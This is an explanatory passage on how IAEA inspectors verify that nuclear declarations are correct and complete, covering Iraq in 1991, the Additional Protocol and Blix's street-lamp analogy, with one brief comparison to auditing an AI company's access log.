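Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between checking a list and looking for what is missing from it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, the international inspectorate, which verifies that the declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the material on it has not gone into weapons, and complete if the country has no other material or activities it should have declared.

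For about 20 years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme, Rockwood recounts in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Rockwood, a former lawyer at the agency, argues that its agreements had always required it to check that declarations were complete. Its governing bodies confirmed this in a series of decisions between 1991 and 1993. A reform programme that began at the end of 1993 led the agency to assess each country as a whole instead of one site at a time.

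Inspectors needed information from outside the declarations to find what was missing from them. In Iraq, the little they had came from other governments, and an IAEA account describes how the team used it to start tracing a suspected uranium enrichment programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors regular access to more information and places.

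The agency words its conclusions according to the access it had. In its statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use for 78 countries that had the basic agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. An auditor who has seen only an AI company's access log could likewise vouch for the entries but could not confirm that no other copies exist.

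Some countries objected that inspectors can't prove a negative, and Hans Blix, who led the agency in the 1990s, accepted that no inspection system could give absolute assurance that a country had no undeclared activities. But he compared looking only at declared sites to searching for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. In 2003, inspectors looked for signs that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme and found none. They couldn't prove that it hadn't, but according to Rockwood the search justified a high degree of confidence, and they turned out to be right.
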